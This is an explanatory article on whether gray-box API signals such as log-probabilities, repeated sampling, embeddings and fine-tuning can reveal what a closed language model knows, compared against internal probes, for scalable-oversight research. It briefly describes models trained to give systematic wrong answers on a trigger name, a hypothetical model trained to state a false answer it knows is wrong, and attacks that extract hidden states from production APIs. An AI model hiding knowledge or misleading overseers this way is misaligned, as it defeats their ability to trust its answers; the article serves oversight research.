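# Gray-box signals in commercial model APIs as substitutes for internal access

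## Why oversight studies want to know what a model knows

Large language models write text by predicting how a given text continues. Companies keep the weights of many of the strongest models (the billions of numbers a model acquires in training) on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text to the model and receive text back. These are called closed models, while open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and inspect. Some APIs also return other information, such as the probability the model gave to each word it wrote, or let customers train the model further on their own examples. These extras are called gray-box signals. They interest researchers who study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at a task, because these researchers often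 need to find out whether a model had the right answer available when it gave a wrong one.

### One wrong answer, two explanations

Oversight researchers can study the problem with existing models through sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task at which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers out of the model without help from the experts, who only check the results at the end. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at the AI company Anthropic. Their participants chatted with an AI assistant while answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and the test's answer key stood in for the experts. The participants got 75% right on average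 with the assistant's help and 57% without it. The model also got 57% when the researchers asked it the questions directly.

One participant had to say which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The correct answer was authoritarian, but the participant chose "democratic" after three separate conversations with the assistant. In the first, the assistant described the experiment in general terms and spoke well of the democratic group. In the second, the participant asked whether laissez-faire leadership had produced the most work, and the assistant said no and named the democratic group instead. In the third, the participant asked the same question about authoritarian leadership. The assistant again said no, but this time it put "participative" leadership first, ahead of both the authoritarian and the democratic style.

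The transcript doesn't show why the assistant erred. The model may never have learned Lewin's result, or it may have learned it and failed to produce it, perhaps because so much writing on management favors democratic leaders. The study's conclusion about its supervision method should depend on which is true. If the model never learned the fact, no style of questioning could have drawn it out, and the best the method could do was leave the participant unsure. If the model had learned it, the method failed at its purpose, and different questions or further training might have worked. Interpreting the overall score also requires knowing how much the model learned. A score of 75% is close to the maximum if the model learned about 76% of the answers, but well below it if the model learned 95%.

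Bowman and colleagues define their terms around this distinction. They call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), gets it to perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable but does badly when someone simply asks. They also concede that chat draws out only what the assistant will produce on direct request, and they think the model likely contains a good deal more.

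Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, found that errors caused by missing knowledge and errors made despite knowing the answer respond to different remedies. They asked three small open-weight models a large set of trivia questions, repeating each question six times under a neutral prompt. If the right answer never appeared, they counted the fact as missing. If it appeared every time, they counted the fact as known and then altered the prompt, for instance by placing three wrongly answered questions before the real one. The models then answered between 4% and 24% of the questions on known facts wrongly. Adding an instruction to be factual and precise corrected between 9% and 51% of these errors, depending on the model and the prompt, but only about 1% to 3% of the errors on missing facts. Part of this difference comes from the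 sorting, since a model that has missed a question six times out of six is unlikely to get it right on the seventh try. The result still supports their advice that a model should look up a fact it lacks or abstain, while a better prompt may be enough when it knows the fact.

### How far text alone can go

With enough prompts, a researcher can do part of this sorting from text. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counts as holding a fact if it can supply the fact when shown the article up to that point. Four questions in different wordings, two of them in reverse, test whether it can also recall the fact. For example, a model may know that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail when asked which famous band first played there. By this measure GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, closed models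 from OpenAI and Google, hold 95–98% of the facts but fail to recall 25–33% of them unless they can write out some working first. Developers very likely train on Wikipedia, so these figures may not carry over to obscure exam material. If they do, many of a strong model's factual errors come from failed recall.

The method requires the right answer, for grading, and a passage like the one from which the model learned that answer. A supervisor in a sandwiching experiment has neither. The researcher who runs the experiment has the answer key and could try the sorting afterwards, but finding a suitable passage for each exam question is harder.

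Some answers also never appear, however often one asks. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same designation. In 1,000 sampled answers, the model favored BMW and sometimes gave "Volvo", but never "Volvo Buses". Anyone reading only those answers would conclude that the model had confused the bus with the engine and did not know the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues could check whether it did because they had access to the model's internals.

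### Tokens, activations and probes

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it writes, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one, usually with some randomness. Researchers mostly work with the logarithm of that probability, called the log-probability or logprob. To get these probabilities from the input text, the model computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. These never appear in the output, and they can contain information that the answer does not show.

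A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some property from the activations. The researcher collects examples with known labels, such as right and wrong answers to trivia questions, records the activations while the model processes each one, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe in this way and applied it to the bus question, alongside two scores that need only token probabilities:

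| Proposed answer | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

P(True) is the probability of the token "True" when the researcher asks the model whether a proposed answer is correct. It rates "Volvo Buses" much higher than the probability of writing the answer does, but does not distinguish it from "BMW Group". The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, including two that the table leaves out. This hand-picked case shows only that the gap can exist.

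Latent knowledge is information that a model holds but does not state. *Split Personality Training* (2026), a paper on training a model to report on itself, traces work on eliciting latent knowledge to Christiano and colleagues in 2021 and to Burns and colleagues in 2023, who found that models encode truthful representations even when their output is unreliable. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes, especially on the middle layers, could usually still recover the right answer.

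Probes are the best evidence available, but they are not a gold standard. A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones across many questions may be detecting the model's uncertainty, and Gekhman and colleagues point out that a model can know an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. They therefore compare candidate answers to the same question. Calderon and colleagues consider it an open question whether methods that read internal states reliably capture what a model has stored. They suggest that the right prompt would elicit some of the knowledge that seems accessible only through the internals.

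A common measure in this literature is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Mallen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.95 for a detector of untruthful behavior, which means that it gave the untruthful case the higher score in about 95 of 100 such pairs.

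Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of being right, so answers given with 80% confidence should be correct 80% of the time. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, human-model teams answering MMLU questions were right only 81% of the time when their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%. A score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated, since halving every value doesn't change the ranking.

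### Black, gray and white boxes

Probing needs activations, and for a closed model only the provider has them. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define the types of access that most of the later debate starts from. With black-box access, a person can design and send inputs and analyze the outputs. Gray-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as sampling probabilities. White-box access covers everything, including weights, activations and the ability to fine-tune. They add "de facto white-box" access, which lets an outsider run any analysis on the model without being able to copy the weights, and "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

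For closed models, gray-box access comes down to text plus some limited extra signal, without weights or activations. A researcher looking into the Lewin question through an API might have four signals to work with:

- **Token log-probabilities.** Put the question with its lettered options and compare the probability of "C", the right answer, with that of "B". A near tie would suggest something quite different from 99% on "B".
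- **Sampling consistency.** Ask the question twenty times in fresh conversations and count how often the answers agree.
- **Embeddings.** Send the answers to the provider's embedding service, which returns a list of numbers representing each text, and check whether the answers cluster together or scatter.
- **API fine-tuning.** Have the provider train the model on a few hundred other exam questions with correct answers, none of them about Lewin, and ask again. If "authoritarian" now comes out reliably, the model probably held the fact all along.

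Two of these fit the scheme awkwardly. Sampling consistency can be measured from text alone, so it needs only black-box access. Casper and colleagues' table lists fine-tuning only under white-box and de facto white-box access. But customers of a commercial fine-tuning service cannot see weights or activations and can run only the training the provider allows, so gray-box is the better label.

### The dispute over black-box audits

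People in AI auditing disagree about whether outsiders need more than text, and they define an audit differently. Casper and colleagues define it as a structured evaluation that identifies risks and improves transparency by checking models and methods against specific requirements. They raise five objections to auditing from inputs and outputs alone. First, testers cannot cover the enormous range of possible inputs. Second, they cannot examine components separately, such as a filter between the model and the user. Third, their results can mislead, as when a system passes statistical tests for discrimination but its underlying reasoning is still biased. Fourth, explanations obtained from outside are often unreliable, and language models' accounts of their own decisions tend not to match the process that produced them. Fifth, the findings give little guidance on how to fix the problems.

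One of Casper and colleagues' arguments for internal access bears directly on latent knowledge. Suppose an auditor worries that a model flatters its users' politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it doesn't. If a classifier couldn't tell from the model's activations whether a user had come across as conservative or liberal, that would be much stronger evidence that the model doesn't flatter them. They admit that such methods are imperfect. They also say little about gray-box access except that many gray-box attacks are inefficient versions of white-box ones, so their paper leaves open how much of the gap between black-box and white-box access a few extra signals could close.

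Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor, was not persuaded. Her post on the mathbabe blog, *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), responds to the five complaints one by one. She thinks an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, for instance whether a system treats Black patients worse than others. In her view, the engineers who will fix the problem should find out where and why it occurs, and an auditor who did both jobs would have a conflict of interest. She also rejects the charge that black-box auditors depend on invented inputs, because she uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people. She is not concerned with a system's internal reasoning if it consistently passes a good battery of discrimination tests.

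This is a strong reply under O'Neil's definition of an audit. It does not help much with the Lewin question, where everyone already agrees that the answer was wrong and the open question is why. An oversight study tries to diagnose the cause, which is work that O'Neil assigns to someone else.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take a position between these two. They define an audit as a systematic assessment of an organization, system or process, often against criteria set in advance. They think auditors should get at least black-box access, partly because evidence from a system's own responses can clearly be attributed to that system, while other evidence is less conclusive. They don't think black-box access is always enough, and give log-probabilities as an example of what might supplement it. How much more an auditor needs depends on the hypothesis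 being tested, and the same seems true of oversight studies.

In the most recent contribution, *Fade to grey*, Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) consider an outside auditor facing a platform that may try to cheat, as a carmaker once did by building cars that cut their emissions when they detected a test. In their view, auditors work with black boxes because they have to. White-box methods need fewer queries but must be tailored to each system, and each additional assumption the auditor makes about the system gives the platform another opportunity for manipulation. Le Merrer and Tredan want auditors to use gray-box methods, but with assumptions "as dark as possible" and with outside enforcement, such as legal powers to access data on the platform's servers, to check that those assumptions hold. Oversight researchers rarely have reason to suspect a provider of cheating, but they too depend on what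 the provider reports, because they cannot recompute an API's log-probabilities without the model's weights.

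## What each API signal can carry in principle

A language model runs its input through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of activations for every token, using the lists from the layer below. The final hidden state, h, is the list that the top layer computes at the last token. The model predicts the next token only from h, so a log-probability can carry only information that is still present in h.

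### From the hidden state to log-probabilities

The model stores a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. It multiplies each number in h by the matching number in the row and adds up the products, which gives the token a score called a logit. If W is the table of all these rows, then

logits = W·h

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For token i, with logit zᵢ,

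P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, whose logarithms are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Each log-probability is the token's logit minus the same constant, so the differences between tokens are unchanged.

The hidden state is far shorter than the list of logits. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, report that it has 4,096 to 8,192 numbers in LLaMA, an open-weight model family from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimate that it has 4,096 numbers in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. That model's logits are all weighted sums of the same 4,096 numbers, so they can't vary independently. If h had only two numbers, for example, anyone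 who knew W and the logits of two tokens could normally work out all the others. With 4,096 numbers, the logits lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions, and Finlayson and colleagues prove an equivalent limit for the probabilities.

The same reasoning also works backwards, from the output to h. Subtracting one reference token's log-probability from those of 4,096 other tokens gives 4,096 differences, each a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in h. That makes 4,096 equations for 4,096 unknowns. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses this to recover a hidden state of d numbers from d + 1 log-probabilities. It estimates that GPT-3.5 Turbo requires around 4,600 log-probabilities, a little more than the earlier estimate implies.

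An outsider doesn't know W, so they recover h multiplied by an unknown matrix. In principle, this makes no difference to a linear probe, which adds up activations using learned weights, because different weights can undo the multiplication. A researcher with the full vector of log-probabilities could therefore train something very close to a probe on the final layer. The match isn't perfect, partly because APIs return numbers of limited precision. Some tokens also have almost the same weights and contribute almost the same equation, so Nazir and colleagues got better results from a random set of tokens with 100 more than needed.

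### What a list of 20 tokens leaves out

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned the full vector. Those that gave log-probabilities gave them only for a few top tokens. A list of 20 yields 19 differences, and therefore 19 equations for 4,096 unknowns. The list also shows the total probability of all the other tokens, but not how it is divided among them. Many different hidden states would produce the same list. The 20 tokens also change from one question to the next, so a researcher can't treat them as a fixed set of measurements, the way a probe treats activations. Carlini and colleagues found a way to rebuild the full vector from short lists, but OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive.

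A short list may still contain the tokens that matter. If the question about Lewin's leadership experiment has four lettered options, the list will normally include all four letters. The list also identifies each token, but earlier detectors of false answers discarded the identities and kept only the probabilities, as Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*. Such detectors can't distinguish a model that splits its probability between "big" and "small" from one that splits it between "big" and "huge", although the choice between "big" and "huge" hardly affects the meaning.

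### What the final layer may drop

Even the full vector reflects only the final hidden state, whereas a probe can read any layer. Suppose one number in a middle layer is positive when the model reads a true statement and negative when it reads a false one. If the prompt asks for a French translation, the next word doesn't depend on whether the statement is true, so the later layers need not pass that number on. The final hidden state could then be identical for true and false statements, and so could every log-probability. The "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues are an extreme case, because probes on their middle layers usually recovered answers that the output contradicted.

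This limit applies to one prompt at a time, because a different prompt leads to a different computation. Information that stayed in the middle layers during the translation request may reach the output if the researcher asks whether the statement is true. Failing to find knowledge in one set of log-probabilities is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### Scoring a whole answer

Answers usually run to several tokens. The probability that a model writes answer a to question q is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it:

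P(a|q) = P(a₁|q) · P(a₂|q, a₁) · … · P(aₙ|q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The logarithm of this product is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. For text that the model has just written, the API only has to return numbers that the software already computed. Scoring an answer that the researcher supplies requires the probability of each token in that answer, given the tokens before it. In the question about the Volvo B58 bus, a model that writes "BMW" may have "Volvo" on its list for the first token, but the lists don't include the probability of "Buses" after "Volvo", because the model continued from "BMW".

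Anyone can run a chosen text through an open-weight model and read off the probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues did this with the correct answer whenever sampling hadn't produced it, which happened for 64% of their questions on average. With a closed model, this is possible only if the API scores supplied text. This matters for oversight studies because, after a wrong answer, the most interesting candidate answer is usually one the model did not write.

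Lettered options avoid the problem by turning each candidate into a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic used this format in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and stressed that the model must see the options before it chooses. Otherwise, the probability of one answer is split across phrasings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". However, the question then tests recognition. A model that picks "authoritarian" from four options may be unable to produce it unaided.

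The product has another defect, which is that every extra token makes it smaller. Many researchers therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

P_norm(a|q) = P(a|q)^(1/n)

An answer of two tokens at 0.6 each has a probability of 0.36, and an answer of five tokens at 0.8 each has a probability of 0.33. Normalizing for length changes the scores to 0.6 and 0.8, which reverses the order. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) notes that this correction has little theoretical justification and interprets it as assuming that long and short answers are equally uncertain on average. On trivia questions with short reference answers, a long answer may itself be a sign of uncertainty, in which case normalization discards useful evidence.

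P(True) avoids the problems of answer length and phrasing by having the model judge a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question, a proposed answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", then read the probability of "(A)". This requires the probability of only one token, however long the proposed answer is, so it suits an API that returns only a short list of token probabilities. The model also runs a new computation on the proposed answer, so information that didn't reach the first output may reach this one.

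Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% for typical answers. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Models also tended to rate their own answers as plausible, and they usually cannot distinguish their own text from someone else's. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped on short-answer tasks. A more basic limit is that the prompt is about what people generally accept as true, so a popular misconception may score well.

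Raw probabilities in any of these forms need care if the model was further trained as a chat assistant. Kadavath and colleagues found that such models looked badly miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that dividing the logits by 2.5 before the softmax largely fixed this. With two options, the division changes how confident the model appears but never changes which option ranks higher.

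### Counting repeated answers

Repeated samples give an estimate of an answer's probability from text alone. If the true probability is p, the share in n independent samples has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model gives an answer 60% of the time, the standard error of the estimated frequency is 0.11 with 20 samples and 0.015 with 1,000. Twenty samples therefore can't reliably distinguish a rate of 60% from one of 45%. However, counting samples includes all the phrasings of an answer, while P(a|q) for a single phrasing does not.

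The formula fails for an answer that never appears, since a share of zero would imply an error of zero. An answer with probability p is absent from all n samples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n. So when 1,000 answers did not include "Volvo Buses", the model's rate of giving it was below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. With only 20 samples, the bound would have been almost 14%. A log-probability can show much smaller chances, such as −11.5 for 1 in 100,000, if the token is on the returned list.

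These calculations assume that sampling follows the model's own probabilities, but the settings often change them. The software divides the logits by the temperature before the softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities of two possible tokens from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.69 and 0.31. Low temperatures therefore make answers look more consistent, and *HACK* (2025) reports more errors that appear certain at 0.5 than at 1. Samplers can also exclude unlikely tokens. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues drew each token from the most likely ones that together made up 90% of the probability, up to a maximum of 50. An answer whose first token is excluded will never appear, however many samples are taken, so the 3/n rule sets no limit on its original probability.

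### Semantic entropy

Before counting, someone has to decide which answers are the same. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. Entropy is a standard measure of how widely probability spreads over the possibilities, and over these three strings it is 0.94. Once the two versions of "Paris" count as one answer with a probability of 0.9, it falls to 0.33, which better reflects how little doubt there is. They call this second value semantic entropy. With p(c) as the total probability of the answers that share meaning c,

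SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where the sum runs over all the meanings. To group the answers, they use a smaller language model that judges whether one statement implies another. Two answers go together if each implies the other in the context of the question.

Suppose a researcher asks the Lewin question ten times without options, and the model answers "democratic" six times, "authoritarian" three times and "laissez-faire" once. Using these shares as probabilities gives

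SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

in units called nats, which come with the natural logarithm. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones 2.30. If "authoritarian" had come up six times and "democratic" three, the result would still be 0.90. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers scatter and takes no account of which one is right.

Farquhar and colleagues call this version discrete semantic entropy. It requires only text, and they developed it because GPT-4 did not expose output probabilities at the time. The standard version adds up the probabilities of the sampled texts instead of counting the texts. Published values are not always comparable, even for the standard version. Kuhn and colleagues average −ln p(c) over the groups with equal weight, which would give 1.34 for group probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Farquhar and colleagues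 rescale the group probabilities to add up to 1, then weight each group by its probability, as in the calculation above.

An estimate from ten samples is also rough. If a single "democratic" answer had been "laissez-faire" instead, the value would have risen from 0.90 to 1.03. The estimate also tends to be too low, because rare answers are often missed. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples, and the uncertainty it represents is then left out of the sum. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirms that the discrete version is too low at practical sample sizes. Better estimators exist. *SENECA* (2026) proposes one for small samples but notes that no estimator of this type of entropy can be unbiased in general.

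Grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Farquhar and colleagues' method put these answers in separate groups and flagged the model as uncertain, though they do not conflict.

### Errors that look confident

Semantic entropy detects errors that vary from sample to sample. A model that makes the same mistake every time gets a score of zero. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) gives an example in which a model was asked to divide a third by a half. The model divided 3 by 0.5 and got 6, but the right answer is two-thirds. Its other sampled responses took much the same approach, and the semantic entropy was 0.

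Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude errors learned from bad training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and lies told in pursuit of a reward. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) gives "confabulation" almost the opposite meaning: a wrong answer that the model repeats under every equivalent wording of the question. That paper uses "semantic illusion" for an error that disappears under at least one other wording. Repeated samples of one wording vary only the random choice of tokens, so they can miss an error that depends on the phrasing. Asking in several wordings can expose such an error, even if each wording gives consistent answers.

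Latent knowledge is harder to detect from these signals. Suppose one model learned from its training data that Lewin's democratic group produced the most work, while another learned the correct result but later training has led it to write "democratic". If both assign the same probabilities to every possible answer, including 99% to "democratic", their log-probabilities and expected samples for this question are identical, so no calculation on those numbers can distinguish the mistaken model from the misleading one. A probe might distinguish them if the correct result leaves a trace in the second model's activations.

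Confident errors of this sort also occur without anyone planting them. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where a changed prompt leads a model to get a known fact wrong, the same kind of error that Simhi, Herzig and colleagues studied in 2024. It measures certainty by the probability of the first answer token, that token's lead over the runner-up, and semantic entropy. One of its prompts was written as if by a child who needs help with a school project. Depending on the model and the measure, between 10% and 40% of the resulting errors scored above the certainty threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones.

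The remaining 1% of probability could still provide a clue. In the misleading model, "authoritarian" might come second at 0.8%. A top-20 list would show it, while twenty samples would miss it about 85% of the time. But a runner-up may only be a common word in similar texts, so finding it doesn't prove that the model holds the fact. The researcher could ask for P(True) on "authoritarian", though a model trained to maintain the false answer might reject the true one there too.

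### One chain of reasoning or many

A reasoning model writes a chain of working before its answer, and providers often hide this chain from the user. By the time the model reaches the answer, the chain is part of its input. Let r be a chain. The probability of answer a is then an average over all the chains that the model might write:

P(a|q) = Σᵣ P(r|q) · P(a|q, r)

Suppose that 60% of the reasoning chains on the Lewin question conclude that the authoritarian group produced the most, after which the model writes "authoritarian" with a probability of 0.99. The other 40% favor the democratic group, and after those the probability of "authoritarian" is 0.01. The overall probability of "authoritarian" is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. A researcher who makes one request and converts the answer's log-probability to a probability will probably see a value near 0.99, whichever group the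 chain favored. That value measures how closely the answer follows from the chain, not how often the model would reach the same conclusion if it started again.

Repeated sampling does measure this, because every new request draws a new chain. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method as "sample-and-marginalize", which draws a varied set of chains and takes the most frequent final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. If the API also returns the answer's log-probability, a researcher can average P(a|q, r) over the sampled chains instead of counting answers. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) builds its answer scores from such averages. In the example, averaging over 20 chains lowers the standard error only from 0.110 to 0.107, because nearly all the uncertainty lies in which chain the model writes.

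A small experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows how strong the effect of earlier text can be. A model that takes both images and text reasoned about and answered 200 problems from MathVista, a set of math questions with images, several times in the same conversation. Its first answers had log-probabilities clearly below zero. After one round, with the earlier reasoning and answer still in the context, the values moved close to zero, which corresponds to near certainty. The reasoning doesn't have to contain the answer word for word to have this effect, as long as it leads to that answer.

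The probability of the whole text, including the chain, is no better a substitute. A chain of 500 tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of about 10⁻²³, which mostly reflects its length and wording. *PiCSAR* (2025) therefore separates confidence in the reasoning from confidence in the answer given the reasoning. This requires log-probabilities for the chain, so it fails where the provider withholds them. A researcher could also switch reasoning off, if the API allows it, and read P(a|q) directly. But this gives the probability of an answer without reasoning, and a model may do much worse that way on questions it can solve by reasoning.

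### What embeddings can add

The word "embedding" has two meanings in this literature. Finlayson and colleagues use it for the hidden state h, as do Farquhar and colleagues when they report that they could not get embeddings from GPT-4. An embedding service instead returns vectors that represent a text the customer sends in. If the provider runs a separate model for this, the vector depends only on the text. The service would return the same vector for "democratic" whether a model wrote it out of ignorance or against what it had learned. The vector therefore adds no information about the state of the model that wrote the text beyond what the researcher already has in the text itself.

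Embeddings can still save work when comparing many sampled answers, because a researcher can group answers with similar vectors. This can replace the implication test in semantic entropy and takes less computation, but it is probably cruder. "The authoritarian group produced the most" and "the democratic group produced the most" contradict each other, but their vectors may be close because they share a topic and nearly all their words. Nazir and colleagues met a related problem when they compared recovered prompts with the originals, and left embedding similarity out of their results because its values tend to be very high.

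### Why fine-tuning is an intervention

Log-probabilities and samples come from the original model, while fine-tuning produces a different one. To predict whether a model could answer a question, Kadavath and colleagues added a new output and trained the entire model along with it. Farquhar and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its final hidden states to make the same prediction. A fine-tuning API lets customers change the model but not read its hidden states. If the new model answers an exam question with "authoritarian" after training on other questions, the original may have held the fact, but the training may also have taught the model what exam answers tend to look like, or improved its guessing. Distinguishing these explanations requires control experiments. Fine-tuning can, however, reveal knowledge that never appears in the original model's outputs,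 because it changes the layers that knowledge would have to pass through.

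## Comparisons with internal probes on open-weight models

With an open-weight model, researchers can compute the signals an API would return, train a probe on the same answers, and compare the probe with those signals. Gekhman and colleagues did this in *Inside-Out*, the study behind the Volvo B58 example. They first had to define what it means for a model to know an answer it doesn't give.

### Knowledge as ranking

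Gekhman and colleagues treat knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. A scoring method gives a number to every candidate answer to a question. Pair each right answer with each plausible wrong one, and

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0.5 for random scores. It depends on the scoring method as well as the model. External methods can use only token probabilities, while internal methods can also use activations. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal method reaches a significantly higher average K than every external one.

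The bus question had six candidate answers. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" were right, and "BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis" were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Scoring method | Wrong answers below "Volvo" | Wrong answers below "Volvo Buses" | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| The same, normalized for length | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
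| P(True) | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| Probe | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 8/8 = 1 |

P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie doesn't count as a win. The probe scored the right answer higher in all eight pairs, though one margin was narrow, at 0.080 for "Volvo" and 0.065 for "BMW Group". K measures only the order of the scores, so it doesn't reflect that the probe gave every candidate less than 0.5. Anyone who used 0.5 as the cutoff for accepting single answers would have rejected both right ones.

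K is closely related to AUROC, but researchers usually calculate AUROC over answers to many questions. A scoring method can then get a high AUROC just by giving higher scores to answers to easy questions, since most of those answers are right. K compares answers to the same question, so scoring easy questions higher doesn't raise it.

### Results for three models

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions were about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because these facts have one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer, produced by always picking the most probable token, and sampled 1,000 more at a temperature of 1. Another language model compared each answer with a reference answer. The researchers checked 1,080 of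 its judgments by hand and estimated its accuracy at over 99%.

Their probe is a linear classifier that reads the hidden state after a question and a candidate answer. They trained it on 2,000 other questions for which the greedy answer was correct, pairing that answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature. They did this because most of the model's ordinary wrong answers would have come from questions it couldn't answer, and the probe might have learned to recognize unfamiliar questions.

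The probe had the highest average K for all three models on all four types of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external method, which was P(True) in every case. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, where the other two external methods were much further behind the probe. P(True)'s result on Llama is encouraging for users of APIs that return only short lists of log-probabilities.

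For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the reference answer to the candidates. In 7.2% of all questions, the model had never produced a right answer and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. The bus question isn't one of these cases because the samples included "Volvo", which counts as right. When the right answer never appears, P(True) might still show that the model knows it, but only if whoever is asking already has the answer, as a researcher with an answer key does.

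### The share recovered

A useful summary for someone choosing between signals is how much of the probe's benefit each one provides:

share recovered = (API signal − baseline) / (probe − baseline)

In one experiment, Gekhman and colleagues chose one of the 1,000 sampled answers to each question by majority vote, by P(a|q), or by the probe's score, and checked whether it was right. The baseline was the greedy answer, which requires no extra signal.

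| Model | Greedy answer | Majority vote | Highest probability | Probe | Share, majority vote | Share, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 22.1% | 23.7% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 48% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.8% | 19.7% | 20.0% | 22.0% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.7% | 22.6% | 23.2% | 23.7% | −10% | 50% |
| Average | 21.2% | 22.0% | 22.3% | 23.7% | 32% | 44% |

On average, majority voting gains 0.8 percentage points, or 32% of the probe's 2.5-point gain. Choosing by probability gains 1.1 points, or 44% of the probe's gain. Gekhman and colleagues don't report these shares, which are calculated from their accuracies for one task. The gains are so small that rounding alone could change the shares by several points. The experiment also leaves out P(True), the best external method, so the best API signal might have a higher share.

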